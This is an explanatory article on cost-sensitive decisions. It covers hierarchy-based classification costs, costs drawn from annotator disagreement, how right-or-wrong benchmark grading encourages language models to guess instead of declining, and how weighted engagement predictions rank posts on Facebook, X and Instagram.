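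Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, argue that average severity per mistake is a misleading measure, because adding mild mistakes lowers the average even if every severe mistake remains. When they retrained these networks and counted the mistakes at each level of severity, they found that this was mostly what had happened. The figures in the table fit this explanation. A network trained with the strong version of the weighted loss makes about 57 more mistakes per 1,000 photos than one trained with cross-entropy. If the other mistakes stayed the same, the extra ones would have an average severity of only 4.4.

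### Applying the tree after training

Karthik and colleagues recommend training a network with ordinary cross-entropy and then choosing the label with the lowest expected cost, as Deng's team had done with older classifiers. In one of their examples, the most probable label is "rose", but "bus" has the lowest expected cost. This can happen when the network divides most of the probability among several related labels, because a label close to all of them has a lower expected cost than the most probable one.

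Karthik and colleagues proved that when costs are based on a tree, the method never changes the answer if the most likely label has a probability above 50%. Suppose label A has probability p, and the smallest group containing both A and B has height h. Switching from A to B adds a cost of h whenever A is right, or h × p on average. It saves at most h in the remaining cases, or h × (1 − p) on average, which is less than h × p when p is above 50%. Labels outside the group don't matter, because they are equally far from A and B.

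Modern networks often give one label more than 50% probability, so the rule only slightly reduced the average severity of the top answer. No method that built the tree into training did significantly better than plain cross-entropy on this measure. The rule was much more useful for ranking several labels. It brought the top five or 20 considerably closer to the correct label than the other methods did, with almost no loss of accuracy. This could help a photo search that uses more than one label for each picture.

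Applying costs afterwards also leaves the network's probabilities intact. On the ImageNet categories, the confidence of the network trained with cross-entropy differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. With soft labels and a β of 5, the gap was 59 points, and it was still 11 points after recalibration. A gap is expected, since soft labels train a network to give some probability to wrong answers. But engineers who later wanted to use a different cost matrix would have to apply it to poor probabilities.

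### Who fills in the table?

WordNet's editors recorded relationships between words and had no reason to consider how much harm a confusion might do. Bertinetto and colleagues open their paper with a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is clearly worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. Judged by distance in WordNet's hierarchy, mistaking the person would be the milder error, because people and trees are both organisms, while a lamppost is an artefact.

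The hierarchy does no better on the Google Photos case. WordNet lists humans among the primates, close to gorillas, and has a separate entry for "person" outside the animals. Labelling a person as a gorilla is one of the mildest mistakes involving an animal if we use the first entry, and as bad as labelling a person as a goldfish if we use the second. In the three-label example, suppose the distance is 1 between a person and a gorilla, and 2 between either of them and a dog. "Gorilla" then has an expected cost of 0.20 and "person" has 0.95, so the lowest-expected-cost rule would choose the insulting label, "gorilla".

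WordNet is imperfect even as a measure of similarity. Deng and colleagues note that it puts tuna the food far from tuna the fish. Its distances are also the same in both directions, although labelling a person as a gorilla is far more harmful than labelling a gorilla as a person. Costs based on harm do not have to follow the rules of a tree, so they can lead a classifier to reject an answer with a probability of 85%, as in the example.

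Engineers who write their own costs may do better to apply them after training. Bertinetto's team shuffled the categories in their tree and found that networks trained on it became much worse at keeping their mistakes close to the truth, as measured by the shuffled tree. They concluded that a hierarchy works best in training when it reflects how things look. A cost table based on harm may not reflect this, since the worst confusions can be between things that look alike. Karthik and colleagues ran a similar test and found that applying the shuffled tree's costs after training still worked well.

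A company could avoid estimating every cost separately by giving every mistake a cost of one and then raising it for a few groups of mistakes, such as any animal label on a photo of a person. It is hard to know which groups to include, because a team is likely to list the insults its members know, and users elsewhere may be hurt by other insults. Russell's proposal to keep the machine uncertain about the loss is partly a response to this problem.

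### Costs from annotators' disagreement

Categories are also a crude basis for costs because some photos or comments are much harder to classify than others. Kang and Mussmann derive a cost for each example from the votes of the people who labelled it. If several annotators judge whether an online comment is toxic, the cost of misclassifying it is the size of

ln[(yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)], ignoring the sign.

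Misclassifying a comment with a clear 10–0 vote has a cost of 2.40, about seven times the cost of 0.34 for a comment with a 6–4 vote.

Treating every confusion as equally bad can change how good a classifier looks. On a dataset of 1.8 million comments, a simple model misclassified 5.3% of the test comments but incurred only 1.8% of the maximum possible cost, because most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators had disagreed about. On photos of turkeys that annotators had checked for injuries, the error rate was 6.7% and the cost was 4.2% of the maximum.

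Weighting each example by its cost during training reduced the cost-weighted error by 14.5% for the turkeys, made almost no difference for the comments, and raised the error by 6.6% on a set of plant photos whose costs came from a language model's confidence ratings. Focal loss, a popular alternative to cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently, did much worse. At its stronger settings, models gave nearly every example the same answer. Kang and Mussmann think this is because the examples it gives less weight to are often the clear cases that matter most under their costs.

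Weighting may help when a model can predict from an example how costly a mistake would be. It worked well on artificial data designed to have this property, but the property was not measured in the real datasets.

The votes measure how clear a case is, which is only a rough guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Kang and Mussmann warn that annotators may agree because they share a bias, and that "ambiguous" examples may affect marginalised groups whom the annotators do not represent. For example, if none of the annotators recognises a slur, they may vote unanimously that a comment containing it is harmless, and the method would count removing the comment as a serious mistake. Kang and Mussmann recommend recruiting diverse annotators and checking whether disagreement is concentrated on particular groups.

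## Why do language models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Tests that mark each answer right or wrong use a flat loss, and most give a language model no more credit for admitting ignorance than for a false answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. In one example, they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

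### Right-or-wrong grading as a cost table

The table shows the score for each outcome, and its cost in points lost compared with a correct answer.

| Outcome | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, while declining always has a loss of 1. Guessing is therefore never worse than declining, and it is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, has a lower expected loss than "I don't know".

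This can change which model looks best. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in Nature, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When the team added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini could therefore answer about as many questions correctly as o4-mini, and it scored lower in the original test because it declined more often.

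### When is it cheaper to decline?

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs e and declining costs d. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p)e. The system should decline when this is more than d, or when

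1 − p > d/e.

If misreading a character costs 20 cents and passing it to a clerk costs 2 cents, the machine should decline whenever its chance of error is above 2/20, or 10%. With accurate probabilities, no other rule achieves the same error rate while declining fewer cases. Right-or-wrong grading penalizes declining as much as a wrong answer, so a system should decline only if its chance of error is above 100%, which is impossible.

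The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, use separate costs for a missed case, a false alarm and a review by a human expert. Suppose these are 99, 1 and 0.5 units at the screening clinic. For a patient with a 10% risk, the expected cost is 0.9 for flagging, 9.9 for clearing and 0.5 for review, so review is best. But Singh and colleagues also count the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer were wrong 5% of the time, the expected cost of review would rise to 1.04, and flagging would be best.

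### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question that states a confidence target, t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with d/e equal to 1 − t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2.) The table shows the expected score for answering at each target.

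| Chance of being correct | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer at the first two targets and decline at 90%.

Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the question, in the best-known benchmarks rather than in separate tests of hallucination. A single model can then do best under every penalty by adjusting how often it declines to answer. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that declines when it is less than 50% confident will do well under one scoring system and badly under another.

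### Why errors arise, and why they persist

The 2025 and 2026 papers make two separate claims. One is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage can produce errors even if every statement in the documents is true. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a classifier, by labelling a statement valid if its probability is high enough. Apart from correction terms that are often small, they show that

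rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in classifying statements.

Some statements are impossible to classify reliably. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model can't distinguish the right date from the other 364 if its training data never mentions it. In a simplified setting, the share of such facts that a pretrained model gets wrong is at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because documents mention them often.

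The proof applies to models with roughly calibrated probabilities, which minimising cross-entropy tends to produce. It does not show that every system must hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no separate notion of truth, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination by a model trained on Wikipedia.

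The other claim is that these errors persist because of how models are graded. Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but developers choose their data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, which are higher for models that guess. Guessing provably raises the score, but the proof does not show how strongly developers respond to that incentive. Other factors clearly matter too, since Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, while accuracy remained the dominant measure.

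### What do popular benchmarks reward?

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. On SWE-bench, a faulty fix scores the same as admitting failure. The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

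Humanity's Last Exam, another of the nine, also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Measuring calibration is not a substitute for penalising errors, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

The team also tested whether changing the scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. They added a check to four models, in which each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared the answers and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The table shows accuracy under ordinary grading and the average score when the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors.

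| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalised score | Penalised score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it improved their penalised scores. Stating the penalty in the question also helped by itself. With neither the stated penalty nor the check, GPT-5's penalised score was only 0.05. But the models did not adjust enough to the penalty. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

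### Training with other rewards

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward for factual and mathematical questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so it has the same cost table as right-or-wrong grading. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state its confidence, q, along with its answer. Their reward subtracts the squared error of that confidence:

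reward = correct − (q − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0.

Squared error is a proper loss, so the best confidence to report is the true probability p that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model should still pick the answer most likely to be right. Log loss would not work here because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. The model could get a reward of 0 by giving a certainly wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0%.

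They tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Compared with the usual reward, the new one reduced accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1% and the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after training with the usual reward, and 0.21 after training with the new one. The increase from 0.40 to 0.46 is direct evidence that right-or-wrong rewards can make a model more overconfident on unfamiliar questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of rewards, along with the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

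A calibration reward does not by itself reduce the number of false answers, because the model still answers every question. Someone has to set a confidence threshold below which it declines to answer, as with any classifier that reports probabilities. A three-way reward builds that threshold into training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. Its training method compares several responses to the same question, so "I don't know" ranks above a false answer instead of tying with it.

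*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and rewards uncertainty as highly as a correct answer. After this training, the model Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts, and 27.5% of those in GPQA. A model could earn the maximum reward by declining every question. According to the paper, this did not happen because keeping the answers the model was confident about required less change to its behaviour.

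Developers can also choose a reward between these extremes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for declining to answer across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Benchmarks and models in late 2026

Some evaluations now penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues mention Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains that this rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In June 2026 the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5,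 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

GPT-5.5 also had the benchmark's highest recorded accuracy at its release, 57%, according to Live in the Future. Together these figures imply that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only 6%. By November, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that this then unreleased Google model had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If Artificial Analysis still defines the rate in the same way, Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most about 2% of all questions wrongly. With a penalty of 1 per error, it would score at least 43 points out of 100, against 20 for GPT-5.5, although an update to the benchmark makes this comparison rough.

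Other reports describe progress. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, cites internal OpenAI tests in which GPT-6.1 Terra reduced the rate of factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7%. Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references.

### Difficulties with rewarding "I don't know"

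A model that declines to answer too often is of little use. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that fixed three-way rewards can create. Early in training, most of a model's answers may be wrong, so declining earns more reward than answering. The model can then learn to decline before it has found the correct answers it could have given. Once every sampled response is "I don't know", all the responses earn the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal.

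Whether a model says "I don't know" too often depends on the user. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Most people would prefer "I don't know" to answers that unreliable, but a researcher who could check each one in seconds might want the guesses.

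Confidence is also harder to define for long answers. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 36%, so a model with a 50% target should decline to write it, even though 19 of the claims would be true on average. A better response might leave out the doubtful claims or mark them as uncertain, but a score with only three outcomes gives no credit for doing this well. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it would be natural to count degrees of error in long answers.

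The remaining disagreement is over who should set t. Kalai and colleagues think the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error is likely to do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user. They argue that a test can use arbitrary or even random targets as long as it states them. This works for comparing models, but they concede that users rarely state a target when they ask a question. The developer's choice of reward then affects how readily the model guesses for every user. A 50% target may suit a pub quiz, but not a lawyer's search for precedents. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, and one order that imposed sanctions of more than $110,000.

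Even a well-chosen target t treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sign stating how much weight a lift can carry, where an overestimate is much more dangerous than a small mistake in a student's revision notes. To account for that difference, a developer would need a separate penalty for each kind of error.

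## Who decides what a like, a reply or a report is worth in a social media feed?

A social media app has far more posts than anyone will read, so it has to decide which to show first. Large platforms mostly use a value model, which predicts how likely the viewer is to take each action on a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights determine, for example, how much more likely a like must be to make up for a less likely reply.

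### How predictions become a ranking

For a candidate post c, let p₁(c), p₂(c) and so on be the probabilities that this viewer will like it, reply to it, report it or take some other action. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the score is

score(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …

and the app shows the posts with the highest scores first. This is a form of scalarisation, in which the objectives are different kinds of engagement.

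| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both weigh 1 | Score if a like weighs 0.5 and a reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Post A ranks above post B when likes and replies have equal weights, but a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply reverses the order. Post B moves ahead once a reply weighs more than three times as much as a like. The same predictions produce both rankings, just as one medical model can flag different patients at different thresholds.

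Unwelcome actions have negative weights. In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) gave reports a weight of −234. At that weight, a 0.03% chance that the viewer will report post B is enough to move it back below post A.

An error cost measures actual harm, but a value model scores actions that are only indirect evidence of what a post did for its reader. A reply counts the same whether the reader congratulates or insults the author.

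### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

Facebook's weights became public in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post reported on internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Facebook added emoji reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry" in 2016. From 2017 its value model weighted each of them five times as heavily as a like, because posts that drew reactions tended to keep people using the app.

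In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. One version of the formula assigned one point to a like, five to a reaction or a reshare without comment, and 30 to a substantial comment. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on how close the two people were.

Facebook's researchers soon warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company they had shifted towards negative messages because those now spread further. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, people then saw less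 misinformation and disturbing content and used Facebook as much as before.

The Washington Post's headline began "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'". Critics have objected that this makes anger seem specially weighted, when "love" also earned five points. One of Facebook's documents also described anger as the least used reaction.

The critics are right about the formula, but giving all reactions equal weight can still favour some posts over others. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about political opponents were particularly effective at drawing comments and reactions, and that "Angry" was the most popular reaction in their data. A formula that rewarded all reactions and comments may therefore have favoured hostile political posts without anyone intending it. Comments may have mattered more than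 angry reactions, since one substantial comment earned as many points as six angry reactions.

People at Facebook chose to reward reactions, but they seem to have treated love and anger as equally good signs more for convenience than by deliberate choice. People often use a flat loss, which weights all errors equally, for the same reason.

### X's weights in 2023 and 2026

Twitter released the code of its recommendation algorithm on 31 March 2023. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described this as the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter stored the formula's weights separately from the code because it adjusted them often, so it had to publish them in another file.

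Sources disagree about the weights in Twitter's 2023 recommendation algorithm. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* values a reply at 27 retweets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes or 13.5 retweets. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) also gives a ratio of 27 to 1 between replies and likes, citing Twitter's own file. CSMaP may have read an earlier version of the file, since Narayanan notes that Twitter changed it shortly after releasing it, or someone may have confused likes with retweets.

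Some early readers also reported that a like counted for more than a retweet. They may have been looking at the "light ranker", a simpler model that narrows down the candidates before the main model scores them. Brigadir and Boykis warn in *Awesome Twitter Algo* that the example weights in the light ranker's code probably differ from the ones Twitter used.

X published a new set of working weights on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The table compares Social Media Today's list of these weights with the 2023 figures from Landian News.

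| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | – |
| Follow | – | 4 |
| Copy the link | – | 20 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | −43 ("not interested"), −59 (mute), −31 (block) |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In X's ranking formula, a reply fell from 27 to 10 times the weight of a like, and a report from 738 to 468 times. Copied links now have a great deal of influence. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for apparently ignoring whether people pause on a tweet as they scroll, because rewarding pauses favours posts that people can't help staring at. X now gives a weight of 0.004 to each second it expects someone to spend on a post (*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code).

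X then adjusts the weighted sum to get the final score. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and of replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow, by 0.75. If several of the posts being considered are by the same author, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. In 2023 Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan cautions that this did not mean two to four times as many readers, because the effect of a score on reach depends on how people respond to what they see.

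The weights have kept changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracks the weight for "not interested" through successive releases, from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and then −55.72. The first two increases were exactly 10% and the latest was 5%. Such round steps look more like manual adjustments than the results of an automatic search, though they aren't proof.

Although the penalty for "not interested" grew, it fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. As with a cost matrix, only the ratios between the numbers affect the order, and one change can move several ratios at once. The penalty did grow relative to a copied link, which still weighs 20.

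X also seems to be responding to people who write posts to suit the formula. Mick found labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. Mick also found X's description of a rule that gives labelled posts no credit for predicted replies. One of the switches that would turn this rule on is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was live.

### Does one report cancel 468 likes?

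*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the feed's formula uses the probability that one particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has already received. Many people therefore made a mistake after the August release when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes.

The weights also have to make up for how rare some actions are, as comments in X's code explain. Suppose a typical post has a 4% chance of a like, a 0.4% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance that the viewer will copy the link. (These figures are invented.)

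| Action | Probability | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 4% | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.4% | 5 | 0.020 |
| Copied link | 0.1% | 20 | 0.020 |
| Report | 0.001% | −234 | −0.002 |

Likes, replies and copied links contribute equally to this post's score, although their weights differ by a factor of 40. If all the weights were equal, likes would make up almost the whole score. Reports have by far the largest weight but barely affect this post. A post with a 0.01% chance of a report would lose 0.023, more than likes contribute here.

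The weights still set a trade-off, but between changes in probability. An extra 0.01 percentage points on the chance of a report cancels an extra 4.7 points on the chance of a like. The weights alone don't show how far this reflects X's priorities and how far it only corrects for the rarity of reports. Blocking someone seems a stronger objection than muting them, yet a block has about half the weight of a mute. This might be because of how often people do each, or what X learned from experiments, but the published numbers don't include either. A radar operator's cut-off is ambiguous in the same way, since it can also reflect both priorities and rarity.

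The same weights can also have different effects for different viewers. Suppose a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. For two viewers, post Q's predicted chance of a reply is one percentage point higher than post P's, which adds 0.05 to Q's score. The first viewer likes most posts and might have a 60% chance of liking P and a 40% chance of liking Q. That gap is worth 0.10, which outweighs the difference in replies, so P ranks first. The second viewer rarely likes anything, and the chances might be 3% and 2%. That gap is worth only 0.005, so the difference in replies puts Q first.

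### Instagram's weights come from a search

Engineers at Meta, which owns Instagram, found a rank correlation of 0.69 in Instagram's main feed between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and how often that viewer has liked posts in the past (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Baseline and Incremental*). Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

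Researchers usually try to remove viewers' habits, such as how often they like posts, from the score. Chen and colleagues instead keep the prediction and add a separately weighted term for how far it exceeds the viewer's usual rate. In one simple form, if a post has a 60% chance of a like from someone who likes 50% of posts, this term is 0.10 before weighting. Chen and colleagues also use similar terms for the post's general popularity and the strength of the other candidates.

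They tested six such terms on live traffic, comparing feeds with the original prediction, the new term, both or neither. The feed with both scored best on Meta's metrics in 11 of 13 combinations of a term and a metric. In 26 direct comparisons with a feed that had only one of the two, the feed with both did significantly better in 17 and significantly worse in one. When Meta used the method in other products, it increased sessions and daily active users, which Chen and colleagues call the core measures of visits and retention.

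Meta's engineers tune Instagram's weights with online Bayesian optimisation against what the paper calls "a few north-star metrics", so they do not have to decide how many likes a share is worth. The search tries several sets of weights on real users, estimates how the weights affect the metrics, and uses the estimate to pick the next sets to try. Because it tunes all the weights together, adding a new term can shift the best value of every other weight, and a like may become worth more or less without anyone deciding that it should.

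It is unclear whether such weights count as chosen. The search compares them with many alternatives, so they are not inherited defaults, but it compares them only by their effect on the metrics. Suppose that raising the weight of a reply from 5 to 10 would increase daily visits by 0.1% and the number of angry posts people see by 10%. If the metrics include visits but not anger, the search will pick 10. No engineer has decided that the extra visits are worth the extra anger, and the engineers may not know about the trade-off.

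People still choose the metrics, the list of actions to predict and the limits of the search, and someone approves the result. Engineers who pick a metric for scikit-learn's threshold tuner are in a similar position. At Meta, every new term goes through a live randomised experiment, so the company could measure an effect on angry posts if someone asked for it, but an effect that nobody thought to measure can occur without anyone having chosen it.

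### What engagement ranking shows people

Outside researchers cannot change a platform's weights, so they mostly compare its feed with an alternative. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The team compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, and asked participants about every tweet without telling them which list it came from.

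Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
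| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones. The study covers a single moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effects can't be attributed to the weights alone, because the algorithm differs from a chronological list in other ways, such as including tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow.

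Epstein and colleagues looked more closely at which actions might be responsible. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to estimate which values each post expressed, then examined which posts X was more likely to promote from the accounts users followed.

People's values correlated positively with the accounts they followed (0.30 on average) but negatively with what the algorithm promoted (−0.15 on average). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

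People's likes and reposts matched their stated values, but their replies matched them much less closely. Among Democrats, the average correlation between replies and stated values was −0.07, which fits the idea that people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions Epstein and colleagues recorded. But if X was still using the 2023 weights and all the other actions had been likes, replies would have contributed about two-thirds of the average score. At the August 2026 ratio, they would have contributed about 42%.

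Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm learns to predict more replies, and it shows them more such posts. They say they have not tested this causally. They also have little evidence on individual behaviour, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely agreed with the diagnosis. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he called the reply predictor the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke. X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. Bier said the company gave predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" in July 2026, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

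*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes code that makes a smaller change. It adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one, which quadruples the weight. Bier's statement gives no measurements, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. X kept rewarding replies but gave more weight to the ones likely to be conversations. Facebook could similarly have given love and anger reactions different weights in 2017.

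### Does a different ranking change its readers?

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, that changed what people saw on X without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted the feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

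The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. After three days with their usual feeds, 727 of them spent a week in a test of reduced exposure, in which the extension either moved flagged posts far down the feed or left the feed unchanged. The other 529 were in a test of increased exposure, in which the extension either added flagged posts or left the feed unchanged.

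People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The team equates these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer flagged posts, but this difference had disappeared by the time of the survey after the experiment.

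The effects on engagement were not statistically significant, which Piccardi and colleagues take as a sign that a platform could make the change without losing much engagement. But in the test of reduced exposure, people liked 4.2% of posts and reshared 0.46%, compared with 5.0% and 0.74% in the control group. Differences of that size could be due to chance in a study this small, but a company would want to rule out a real drop before changing the feed for hundreds of millions of people.

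Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) have since tested alternatives in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, also aiming to reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment with two other rankings. One favoured posts that people on both political sides approved of, and in some cases it increased agreement between liberals and conservatives. The other favoured posts likely to make the group's judgments more accurate, and participants answered factual questions more accurately than with random or engagement-based ranking.

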